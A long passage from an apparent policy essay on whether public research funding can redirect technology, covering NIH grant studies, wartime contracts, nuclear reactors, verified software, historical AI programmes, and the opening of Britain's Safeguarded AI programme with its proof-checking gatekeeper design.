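A grant changes the direction of research only if it gets scientists to change topics, and *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) shows that this is expensive. NIH sometimes invites applications on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse, and sets aside $2 million to $3 million for it. Myers compared each scientist's earlier work with the topics on offer and looked at who chose to apply. When a scientist passes up money for a distant topic but applies for the same amount on a closer one, that choice indicates roughly how much more money it would take to draw them to the distant topic.

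In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary of the work, Myers (2019) estimates that scientists have to expect about $4 million before they will take on a project that differs by 30% from their previous work. That is far more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant, and the sum on offer has to be even larger because applicants may not win. Scientists often make changes of that size, but according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*, they are much more responsive to funding calls close to their existing work.

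Myers also compared grant winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years, and the scientists seem to have returned to their earlier topics once they had done the work the grant paid for.

If moving AI researchers to a new subject cost as much as moving biomedical researchers, the $1.5 billion that Carchidi proposes for neuro-symbolic AI would move at most about 375 of them, and only 30% of the way. The cost in AI could be much lower, because a computer scientist who changes subject can often keep the same machines, while a biologist may depend on specialised equipment and cell lines. But other differences could raise it, since researchers who move from training networks to formal proofs have to learn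 a different branch of mathematics, and companies pay AI researchers salaries that few medical scientists earn.

Targeted grants may still be worthwhile, for two reasons. Myers found that more productive scientists tend to pursue them, which may more than offset the extra cost. His figures are also for established scientists, who have spent years specializing. A doctoral student choosing a first subject has far less expertise to give up, so funding students and new posts probably redirects more research per dollar than paying professors to change subjects.

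The length of a grant may matter as well as its size. Myers and Tham (2023, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*) asked American academics how hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms would change their research. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Untenured researchers need publishable results before their next job application, however long the grant is. Both longer and larger grants made academics less concerned with speed. Answers about hypothetical grants are weaker evidence than the choices of real applicants, but these suggest that a programme for a slow, unfashionable method should pay for secure posts as well as projects.

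### When the change lasted

The American research effort in the Second World War was far bigger than the NIH grants that Myers studied, which were small additions to a large and settled system. Before 1940 the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945 a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The contracts covered radar, early computing, rockets, mass-produced penicillin and much else. At the peak, almost one in eight American patents came from government-funded research, more than five times the share before the war or in recent decades.

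Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, gathered the records of all these contracts and divided American invention into clusters, each covering one technology in one county. Before the war, patenting followed the same trend in clusters that later received a lot of money as in the rest. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no contracts. The extreme case is Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, where electronics patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell when the contracts ended, and by 1960 had climbed again to ten times the pre-war level.

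The growth continued for a quarter of a century after the agency closed. Later federal spending helped, but clusters also grew without it. New companies started nearby and others moved in, drawn by the people and knowledge already there. The firms and inventors who had held the contracts did not account for the increase.

The direction of American research also changed. Gross and Sampat compared patenting in the United States with patenting abroad, technology by technology, and found a lasting American shift toward the fields that had received contracts, above all electronics and communications. In *America, Jump-started*, a draft of the paper, Gross and Sampat (2020) estimated that American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting by 1970 in the most heavily funded quarter of technologies.

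Wartime funding had a lasting effect because it was large and concentrated enough to attract other people, who then had their own reasons to stay. This is consistent with Myers, whose scientists drifted back within five years, because the original recipients did not carry the new direction forward in either case. A funder with a modest budget might come closer to the wartime effect by paying for 200 people in two or three places than by spreading the same money over 200 universities.

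The comparison with AI has limits, though. Officials chose technologies that already looked important, so some of the growth might have happened without the funding, although pre-war trends show no sign of this. The armed forces also bought what the laboratories developed, and radar had no strong established competitor to displace. The wartime contracts show that public money can start a new field, which is easier than reviving a method that has already fallen behind.

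### A reactor chosen for submarines

Public money decided a contest between rival nuclear reactor designs, with results that nobody had planned. A reactor needs a fluid to carry away heat, and most designs also need a material that slows neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. In the 1950s engineers had several promising combinations. Britain and France favoured gas for cooling and graphite for slowing neutrons. Canada used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The American "light-water" reactor used ordinary water for both jobs.

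Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which developed them intensively because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. When the American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, its engineers knew light water best, and the station that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 grew out of naval work. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered electricity companies complete light-water plants at fixed prices, and lost money on them to win the market. By the time other designs were ready to compete, engineers had years of experience operating light-water reactors. France gave up its own gas-graphite design at the end of the 1960s, and most of the world's power reactors today use light water.

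In this case the state created the lock-in that a later government would have had to overcome. It was both funder and customer when no commercial market existed. It chose light-water reactors because they could fit inside a submarine, which has little to do with what makes a good power station. Cowan regards light water as probably inferior for generating commercial power.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection about keyboards also applies to this last judgement. The rival reactor designs never received comparable development, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Britain did persist with gas-cooled reactors, and several of them suffered severe delays and cost overruns. There is a strong case that early state demand fixed the direction, but a much weaker one that the direction was wrong.

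AI funders could make a similar mistake. If defence ministries became the main buyers of inspectable AI, researchers might perfect methods for drones, whose specifications can be short and exact, and neglect methods for systems that advise the public.

### Verified software and safer chips

Two more recent programmes are closer to what AI funders have in mind, because both paid for safer computing that the market was not supplying. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran HACMS to test whether formal verification could protect real vehicles from hackers. One of its main components was seL4, the small operating-system core whose proof had taken 20 person-years. A core like this keeps programs strictly apart, so an attacker who takes over a drone's camera software, for instance, cannot use it to reach the flight controls.

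The verified components withstood sustained attacks by specialist testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, according to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for the British programme that now funds AI-written proofs. This is better evidence than most research programmes produce, because the testers were trying to make the method fail.

Adoption has been much slower. The Chinese car maker NIO has built seL4 into the software of some of its electric cars, and seL4 is also used in defence. But almost a decade after the programme's leaders published their results in 2017, Ammann still describes HACMS as showing what was possible in principle, and lists verified operating-system cores and compilers among the things she hopes others will build. She identifies the main obstacle as the work of proving software correct, which has grown disproportionately with the size of the system.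 Even if effort rose only in proportion to length, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years to verify at seL4's rate.

Large neural networks, the incumbent method in AI, have begun to lower the cost of verification. Anthropic's proofs for 123 software libraries came from one such network, which private investors paid for. HACMS did not make verification cheap, but it established that verified software was worth having, so people knew what to do with cheap proofs once they became available. A funder of inspectable AI might reasonably aim for a similarly convincing demonstration, even if it goes unused until something else removes the main obstacle.

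CHERI, a safer design for computer processors, has also taken a long time to develop. Many of the worst security holes arise when a program reads or writes memory outside the area meant for it. Ordinary processors allow this because a memory address is just a number. CHERI attaches limits and permissions to each address, and the processor blocks any access that breaks them. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, began the work in 2010 with money from DARPA. Britain's Digital Security by Design programme later put in about £70 million, with industry promising more. The chip designer Arm built a working prototype called Morello, which went out to testers in 2022.

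By the end of 2025, smaller companies such as Codasip and SCI Semiconductor were offering CHERI designs, mostly for the simple chips inside other devices. No mainstream phone, laptop or server processor used CHERI, for reasons familiar from the theory of lock-in. Chip makers have little reason to include the protection until software uses it, and programmers have little reason to adapt software until chips have it. CHERI's longer addresses also take up more memory, which every customer pays for, while much of the benefit goes to other people whom attackers would have reached through the customer's device.

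CHERI's designers worked to keep the change small. Programmers can reuse most existing code after converting it for the new chip and making some corrections. This corresponds to a degree 2 change in AI, which keeps the paradigm and makes it easier to check. Fifteen years of public support from two governments turned CHERI into a working method and brought it close to market. A degree 3 change in AI would require companies to replace much more.

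### How much of this applies to AI?

The car study's result is clear because the carbon dioxide a car emits depends directly on the fuel it burns, so a tax on fuel is very nearly a tax on the harm. Drivers notice the price every time they fill up, and car makers know this. Nothing about an AI system tracks its opacity or danger as closely as fuel use tracks emissions, so a regulator can't tax opacity or deception in the same way.

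A tax on computing power, the most obvious substitute because chips and electricity are easy to count, could make matters worse. It would fall hardest on sparse networks, which need much more computing than ordinary networks of the same ability. Written reasoning also uses more computing than a direct answer. The tax might slow the whole field, but it would push companies toward compact, opaque systems.

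Researchers who study cars can use patent codes to tell clean technologies from dirty ones. The boundaries are debatable, so Aghion and colleagues repeated their analysis without hybrid cars to check that the result did not depend on them. AI has no accepted patent code for inspectable methods, so a tax or subsidy has no clear target, and a government will find it hard to tell afterwards whether its money changed anything.

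The other large difference is that AI changes faster. Energy economists regard a response as quick when more than half of it arrives within five years, and in the car simulation the clean stock takes 15 years to overtake the dirty one even with a steep tax. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls nearly 30,000-fold in four years, about as long as the effect of a targeted NIH grant lasts. A programme designed around today's leading models may produce results only after those models are no longer in use.

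Fast product cycles give new AI methods one advantage, because companies train new models all the time and could adopt a proven improvement in the next one. A car factory or a nuclear plant, by contrast, ties its owner to a design for decades. This advantage applies only to methods that fit into the existing way of training. A method that needs its own hardware would face something closer to the reactor makers' problem.

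The evidence on people and money probably applies to AI better than the evidence on prices. Specialists in engines, tumours and neural networks are all reluctant to leave what they are good at, and newcomers are easier to attract. Grants add most where the recipients couldn't have raised the money themselves. But in the two cases where public money changed a technology's direction most decisively, wartime electronics and the light-water reactor, the American government was a buyer as well as a funder. It wanted radar sets and submarines urgently enough to pay for whatever worked, and private demand was still too small to draw the engineers away. A government that funds inspectable AI today has to compete for researchers with companies that already have customers for opaque AI.

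## Has public money ever decided which AI methods succeeded?

For much of AI's history, governments faced little of this competition because they paid for most of the research. American defence officials spent heavily on AI that followed written rules, while neural networks received little funding. Japan spent a decade developing computers built for logic. A Canadian institute supported neural networks when few others would, and from 2017 the US Defense Department paid researchers to develop ways to explain AI systems' outputs. These programmes strongly influenced who could work on AI and with what equipment, but none kept a method ahead once cheap commercial hardware suited another better.

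### Defence money and the perceptron

AI began mostly with private money. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American support for computing, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop that launched the field, and two of the workshop's four organisers worked for Bell Laboratories and IBM. IBM then became less enthusiastic about AI, and an internal report from about 1960 argued against broad support for it.

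Public funding for AI grew in 1962, when ARPA (now DARPA) opened an office for information processing. ARPA concentrated its AI money on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and let their researchers choose most of their own problems. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) cites an estimate that ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding for ten years from 1964.

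Nearly all of this money went to symbolic AI, which works from written facts and rules. But the armed forces had also funded its main rival, neural networks. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the Navy funded the laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, the best-known early neural network, and the Navy and Air Force both supported the early work of Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic. When the Navy presented the perceptron to the press in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

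The real machine was much more limited. It learned to sort shapes on a small grid by adjusting the strengths of a single layer of connections. It could tell squares from triangles only if each new shape covered nearly the same part of the grid as an earlier one.

A still simpler task shows why one layer was not enough. Suppose a unit has two inputs with connection weights w₁ and w₂, responds when its total input is above a threshold t, and should respond only when exactly one input is on. It must not respond when both inputs are off, so t can't be below zero. It must respond to either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be above t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also above t, so the unit wrongly responds when both inputs are on. An extra layer of units between input and output solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train one.

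Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved these limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that most of the shift from neural networks to symbolic AI had happened earlier and for other reasons. The usual account is that the book led funders to move their money to symbolic AI, which left neural networks short of funding until the 1980s. But Rosenblatt had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems with his own machines in 1962, and the two other large American groups, at Stanford and at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had already given up on neural networks when the book came out.

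Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at the time. ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it never backed Rosenblatt. A colleague at Cornell University said instead that Rosenblatt once had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and lost it because of the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that restricted the military to research of direct military use. The two accounts differ on the sums, but neither man blamed the book.

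The best evidence that ARPA's choice mattered is that computers were scarce and ARPA had concentrated them in the symbolic laboratories. The neural network group at SRI did not get a computer for simulations until 1964, very late in its project. Two years later the group's leader, Charles Rosen, was running a new AI centre at SRI, and the centre soon committed to Shakey, a mobile robot in the symbolic tradition. The researchers had the skills for either approach, and they followed the field and its funders.

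The officials who had supported Rosenblatt, however, doubted that more money would have helped. Marshall Yovits, Denicoff's predecessor, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless because the electronics it needed did not exist. Yovits and Denicoff were defending their own decisions, but their doubts were reasonable, since none of the three American groups had worked out how to train more than one layer.

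Olazaran is less inclined to accept a technical explanation. He believes that scientific disputes end when one side gathers enough allies, and that people call the winning side technically superior only afterwards. In a later article, he attributes the official version of the debate to symbolic AI's success in building institutions. This institutional success probably explains why so many people took proofs about single-layer networks as proofs about neural networks in general. But the training problem was still a real technical obstacle, as his own research documents in detail.

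ARPA therefore seems to have deepened and prolonged the decline of neural networks in the United States without starting it. ARPA could dominate American AI, but it had no say over other countries or disciplines, where work on neural networks continued. In the 1970s Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain all worked on them, often in research closer to psychology or brain science than to AI.

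### A rival method that won inside a public programme

In speech recognition, ARPA helped a better method win, though most of its researchers favoured a different one. From 1971 it spent $3 million a year for five years on computers that could understand continuous speech. Most teams tried to give the computer the knowledge a human listener uses, such as the rules of English and the likely topic. James and Janet Baker, two doctoral students who had moved to Carnegie Mellon to work on the problem, relied on statistics instead. Their program, which soon outperformed its competitors, estimated how likely each word was to follow the ones before it and chose the sentence that best fitted both these probabilities and the sounds.

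ARPA nevertheless ended the programme in 1976 and dropped the second five years it had planned, partly because nobody had agreed in advance how to test the results. IBM and other companies continued to work on speech recognition. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982, won DARPA contracts from 1986, and in 1997 began selling a dictation program that let people speak without pausing between words.

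The National Research Council concludes that funders should support competing approaches, including some from outside the mainstream, because nobody could have predicted that statistical methods would succeed. When DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, it agreed on clear tests with its researchers and compared all their systems every year. The Council reports that good techniques then spread quickly, but that the comparisons may have narrowed the range of approaches because teams copied whatever had just scored best. A funder of inspectable AI would face the same trade-off. Annual tests of accuracy would push every team toward the most accurate method, so the tests would also have to reward making systems easier to check.

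### Japan builds computers for logic

Japan's Fifth Generation project came closer than any other to what supporters of a new AI paradigm want today. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 and created a central institute, ICOT, to run it. The project received about ¥54 billion over 11 years, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to $417 million and puts the staff at around 100 young engineers.

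ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future computing. The institute therefore adopted logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, the computer can conclude that Anna is Clara's grandmother. A person can check such a conclusion step by step, which nobody can do with a large neural network. Inspectable AI would have been a natural by-product of the project, though it was not the purpose.

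Ordinary computers ran logic programs slowly, so ICOT designed its own. The largest had 512 processors working in parallel. The main target was 100 million logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. David Warren, a British specialist in logic programming, writes in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that the fastest systems at the start of the project reached at most 40,000. ICOT met its target, an improvement of about 2,500 times that Warren calls "quite remarkable".

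By then, though, the target mattered much less. Warren observed in the same evaluation that advanced general-purpose processors already matched or beat ICOT's earlier machines, which handled one step at a time, and he thought commercial parallel computers could come close to its largest ones. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, explains why general-purpose processors kept catching up with specialised ones. The makers of a specialised processor have to recover its development cost from few buyers. A chip that costs $50 million to design adds $50,000 to the price of each machine if there are 1,000 buyers, but only $50 if there are a million. The maker of the popular chip can also spend its larger revenue on a better model, until the chip catches up even on tasks that do not suit it.

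Few people found a use for the project's software, either. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and a colleague reported in a survey that ICOT built its applications only as demonstrations. Japan's computer makers, which had lent the project staff, lost interest because customers saw little they wanted and the programs used a language outside the mainstream. Shapiro (1992), who had believed in the project's direction, concluded that it had shown logic programming to be practical but not clearly superior. He blamed the artificial setting and thought people who need an application should develop it themselves.

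These criticisms are more credible because they come from sympathetic reviewers. Several had built their careers on logic programming, and some had worked at ICOT. That sympathy also makes their praise harder to judge. Warren judged the project a considerable success overall because it had stimulated research around the world and connected Japanese scientists with colleagues abroad. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992), who had spent more than a year at ICOT, wrote that most foreign researchers admired the vision and saw the uncompetitive hardware as the main failure. The *New York Times*, in an article that Watkins reproduces, called the project Japan's "lost generation", but it also mentioned the hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers who had learned advanced computer science from it.

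Warren thought ICOT's rigid plan had done some of the damage. The ministry had set phases, milestones and machines for ten years of basic research, which made it hard to change course. Most of the staff came from companies and left after three years. Neural networks came back into fashion in the second half of the 1980s, about halfway through the project, and ICOT's machines were badly suited to them. With a more flexible plan, ICOT might still have stayed with logic because of who worked there, but it could have moved its software to ordinary computers sooner. Stickel was still urging it to do so in 1992.

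### America makes the same hardware mistake

Japan's announcement alarmed other governments. Britain set up the Alvey programme, and in 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Judging by the National Research Council's annual figures, the program added about $435 million to federal AI spending from 1984 to 1988, and it nearly doubled the total in its first year. The money covered speech, vision, expert systems and faster computers. DARPA tied the work to three demonstrations: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60% of the funds went to industry.

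This portfolio was broader than Japan's, but part of it failed for the same reason. Most American symbolic AI used the programming language LISP, and several companies sold expensive computers designed to run it. General-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, improved so quickly that the market for LISP machines collapsed. The contractors also struggled to meet their ambitious milestones, and users were finding that a small change in knowledge or practice could make an expert system useless.

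But the program did give speech recognition a second chance. Because DARPA funded a broad range of work, it did not lose everything when LISP machines failed, whereas ICOT had tied its software, hardware and main target to a single approach.

### A small institute and a lucky chip

Hinton moved from the United States to Canada in 1987 and became a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which receives money from governments, foundations, companies and individual donors. He also had support from Canada's federal research council for science and engineering, according to CIFAR's own account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). Interest in neural networks had revived in the late 1980s but then faded again. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on how brains and machines learn to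 see, which Hinton led for ten years.

Its members included Yann LeCun, who later shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, and Andrew Ng. In 2005 the programme held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 students, and the school has since taught more than 2,700. Sandusky does not give a budget. An unsigned history, *AI in Canada*, puts it at about C$1 million a year. At that rate, ten years of the programme would have cost less than four months of the Fifth Generation project. The figure is uncertain, but a network of researchers who meet and teach clearly costs far less than an institute that designs processors.

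In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at Toronto entered a neural network in a competition based on ImageNet, a huge public collection of labelled photographs, and it made far fewer mistakes than any other entry. This success can't be credited to a small, long-term programme alone, because Hinton's students trained the network on graphics chips that companies had developed for video games.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that such accidents have often decided which ideas win. Hooker uses the term for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight in a many-layered network, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it twice over the following decades. Networks designed for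 images existed by 1982, but most researchers did not accept deep networks as promising until about three decades later.

According to Hooker, the reason was largely the processor. Training a network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor carries out instructions one at a time and fetches numbers from memory through a narrow channel, so networks with many layers were impractical to train. A graphics chip has to calculate millions of pixels at once, so it does many simple multiplications in parallel, which is almost exactly what training a network requires. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

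People had tried to build parallel machines for AI earlier, some with public money. Many of these machines, including Japan's, suited logic better than neural networks. The company that made the Connection Machine, an American parallel computer, went bankrupt after DARPA's funding ran out. Machines designed for neural networks also appeared in the 1990s, but they had too few buyers to pay for new versions. Research agencies had not been able to create a mass market, and gamers eventually provided one.

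Olazaran attributes the same lean years to institutions and Hooker to equipment. The explanations fit together quite well, because ARPA's favoured laboratories had the computers, and those computers suited the symbolic programs that the laboratories wrote. Hooker says that the long popularity of symbolic AI is hard to separate from how easily it fitted existing machines and programming languages.

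CIFAR kept people working on neural networks in touch with one another and brought students into the subject before it was fashionable, so those people knew what to do with the hardware when it arrived. CIFAR did not create the chips, the photographs or the basic training method, and other groups would probably have combined them before long. Dan Cireșan and his colleagues in Switzerland, for example, were training networks on graphics chips by 2010. A reasonable guess is that the programme brought deep learning forward by a few years and ensured that much of it happened in Canada. Nobody can know what would have happened without CIFAR, and Hooker admits that it is just as hard to know how a rejected idea would have done on different hardware.

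The Canadian government made its much larger commitment after 2016, when the method had already succeeded. That commitment was a national AI strategy, which helped launch three research institutes.

The hardware lottery also affects candidates for more inspectable AI. New chips are increasingly designed for today's networks, and Hooker puts the cost of developing a chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years. One of her examples is the capsule network, a design meant to better recognise objects from different angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that other networks use, so few researchers can find out how good it is. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the same danger for rivals of the transformer, such as systems that write a text by gradually refining all of it at once.

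Hooker was more hopeful about sparse networks, because chip makers already expected them to save money. In 2020 she thought the next few generations of chips or software would probably remove the penalty for scattered zeros. Five years later, scattered zeros were still partly why OpenAI's sparse networks cost so much to run. Chip makers had added support for regular patterns of zeros, which make ordinary networks cheaper to run, but the connections in OpenAI's readable networks follow no such pattern.

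### DARPA pays for explanations

DARPA's Explainable AI programme was the first large publicly funded attempt to make modern neural networks more understandable. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the programme's managers and evaluators, dates the idea to 2015 and the research to 2017 to 2021. The timing was good because deep learning had just become useful to the armed forces, and few companies yet had much reason to study what happened inside it. The programme therefore probably displaced little private research.

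The aim was practical. A soldier or an analyst who receives a recommendation from a machine has to decide whether to act on it. In his programme update, Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the questions such a user might ask, including why the system did something, when it would fail and how to correct a mistake. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, divide the work into three parts:

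- models that learn in a way people can explain more easily
- interfaces that present the explanation to a user
- the psychology of what makes an explanation effective.

The development teams worked on the models and the interfaces, while the psychology was a separate part of the programme. The teams had to test their ideas on two kinds of problem, according to Gunning (2016), a briefing to bidders also called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. In data analysis, a system might pick out events of interest from large amounts of images and video. In autonomy, it might control a vehicle or robot through a series of simulated missions. In its call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, DARPA promised that the programme would end with a software library for defence or commercial developers to build on.

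Including psychology was sensible, because an explanation that only its author understands is of little use to a soldier. But people's reactions can be a misleading measure. Suppose a system labels a photograph as a wolf and highlights the animal's face. The user is likely to trust it more, even if the highlight is inaccurate and the system relied on the snow in the background. A better study would mix right answers with wrong ones and test whether the explanation helps users tell them apart. The managers were aware of the problem. They wanted users to trust a system "appropriately", and ACM SIGCHI's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence* outlines a 2019 talk that ended with a discussion of whether the explanations were correct.

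The same talk covered heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the answer, and Network Dissection, which compares the activity of individual neurons with labelled pictures to find out which ones respond to, say, lamps or trees. Heatmaps are a poor fit for a language model that works through a task for hours, because what the model is trying to do usually matters more than which word most affected its output. Network Dissection has remained more relevant, and Cammarata's recent audit of a language model has much the same aim for each neuron. The programme may have helped to spread the idea, but companies were developing similar methods at the same time, so it is hard to say how much DARPA contributed.

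The tools that companies now use on their leading models have no clear link to DARPA's software library. Anthropic's researchers developed the method for translating activations into words, and sparse autoencoders came into interpretability from signal processing.

Lock-in can't be the main reason, because most of these explanations were meant for the kind of network that was already dominant. Instead, the leading kind of AI system changed. When DARPA wrote its plan in 2016, the most impressive systems classified images or played games, and its test problems reflected that. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, the year the research began, and ChatGPT appeared the year after the research ended. So even degree 1 funding, which seems safest because it improves tools for existing systems, can produce tools for systems that are no longer the important ones.

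### Comparing the programmes

| Programme | How long it lasted | Did it suit mass-market hardware? | What it backed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA's early AI funding | More than ten years from 1962 | Yes, ordinary digital computers | Mostly symbolic AI, at a few centres | Symbolic AI led until the 1980s, but neural networks later overtook it |
| Fifth Generation | 1982 to 1992 | No, it needed its own processors | Logic programming alone | It reached its speed target but found few users |
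| Strategic Computing | From 1983, with ten years planned | Only in part | Several technologies | Speech recognition advanced, but LISP machines failed |
| CIFAR's neural network programme | From 2004, with earlier support for Hinton | Yes, once graphics chips became useful | People working on one unfashionable method | Its members helped to lead deep learning |
| Explainable AI | 2017 to 2021 | Yes | Several kinds of explanation | It produced new methods, but few have a clear link to today's leading models |

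The size of a programme's budget is a very poor predictor of whether its methods succeed. The Fifth Generation project cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and CIFAR's programme seems to have cost a tiny fraction of that. But CIFAR's programme could be cheap only because other people had paid for the chips and a good experiment in 2006 needed little computing. Today, a million dollars a year would not buy much of the computing needed to test sparse networks at the scale of a leading model. Small, long-term grants are more likely to work where the main shortage is of ideas rather than chips, as with ways of writing a usable specification.

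Patience looks more important. Hinton joined CIFAR 25 years before his students' success with ImageNet, and Dragon's dictation software came 26 years after ARPA's first speech programme. The Explainable AI programme had four years. Time alone was not enough. ICOT spent its decade following a plan, while CIFAR's researchers were free to change techniques whenever something better came along, and they did so repeatedly.

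The methods that succeeded differed most consistently from those that failed in how well they fit existing hardware. Every method in these episodes that won a large market ran on machines that people were already buying for other purposes, and governments that tried to create a separate line of computers for AI lost to manufacturers with far more customers. AI is now a mass market itself, so new hardware that makes today's networks cheaper no longer depends on sales to gamers. But a method with no customers is in much the same position as it would have been in 1985, unless a government also becomes a large buyer, as Chinese police forces did for face recognition.

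The evidence on whether a state should choose one method or support several is mixed. The speech programme did well because it happened to include a rival approach, but CIFAR backed a single school of thought, and few people regard that as a mistake. The difference may lie in how much of the field each funder controlled. When a small institute backs one unfashionable method, it adds to the variety of AI research because most other funders are doing something else. When ARPA supplied three quarters of American AI funding, an equally firm preference reduced variety, and researchers it turned down had few other places to go. A large funder can therefore do more for variety by letting several independent people choose projects than by looking for the one right alternative.

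Five programmes cannot establish any of this firmly, especially as they overlapped and influenced one another. They are also a biased sample. People write about CIFAR because neural networks succeeded, and the winners have an interest in crediting foresight. In 2004 its decision would have looked much like a decision to support any other small group pursuing an idea the field had rejected. Some of those groups must also have had loyal funders, and most of the groups were presumably wrong. Nobody seems to have counted them, so a government that wants to copy CIFAR can't tell how many such programmes it would have to pay for to get one success.

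## What happened when Britain paid for an alternative way to build safe AI?

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund ambitious research, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, hoping to show that powerful AI could come with mathematical guarantees of safety. Safeguarded AI backed a neglected approach, as CIFAR's earlier programme on neural networks had. CIFAR's programme ran for eight years before its members' method won a famous competition, but progress elsewhere in AI disrupted Safeguarded AI's plan after about 18 months. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the largest planned grant, almost a third of the budget, before awarding it. The main accounts of that decision come from ARIA's own staff, who have an interest in presenting it as good management.

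### A gatekeeper for the electricity grid

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who became the programme's first director, began with a weakness in existing safety tests. Evaluators put a finite list of questions to a model, or ask skilled people to make it misbehave. A failure reveals a problem, but Dalrymple wrote in his original thesis for the programme that a clean result gives very little assurance about everything the testers didn't try. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold in every situation the system might plausibly encounter. He thought few researchers were working on this because most considered it either impossible or too slow to be worthwhile.

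His solution was a "gatekeeper", a system that would put guaranteed safe AI into practice by blocking any action without a valid proof. One of his main examples was balancing an electricity grid. Great Britain has to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. The usual method of controlling everything from the centre can't cope with so many devices, according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, PSAL Oxford's page on a grid project that ARIA funded. Software agents that learn by trial and error could coordinate the devices, but grid operators won't adopt them without safety guarantees.

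With a gatekeeper, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, covering how power flows, how batteries charge, and how much demand and the weather can vary. Human experts audit it.
2. They write a specification, for instance that the chance of any power line overloading in the next hour must stay below one in 1,000.
3. A powerful AI, confined to a secure facility, produces a narrower AI to control the devices, along with a proof that this controller meets the specification.
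4. A small, simple program checks the proof and rejects the controller if the proof fails.
5. When the controller is running, a monitor compares readings from the real grid with the model. If they disagree, or the proof doesn't cover the situation, a backup controller takes over. The backup performs less well but is safe in a wider range of conditions.

The design relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. One of the kinds of proof that Dalrymple listed, a supermartingale certificate, shows how this can work. In its simplest form, it is a formula that gives every possible state of the grid a danger score and meets three conditions:

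- The score is never negative.
- It is at least 1 whenever a line is overloaded.
- Until a line overloads, the average score at the next moment is never higher than the score now.

If the score starts at 0.0005, the chance of an overload can't be more than one in 2,000, which satisfies the specification. If the chance were 1%, then 1% of the possible futures would each score 1 or more, so the average score would have to reach at least 0.01, which the third condition rules out. An AI might need an enormous amount of computing to find a suitable formula, but the checker only has to confirm the three conditions.

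But if the engineers forget to model that a software update can switch off 100,000 chargers at once, there may still be a blackout even though the proof is valid.

### Three claims to disprove

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which was supposed to disprove a common objection.

| Original area | Objection it was meant to disprove | Planned funding | What happened |
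|---|---|---|---|
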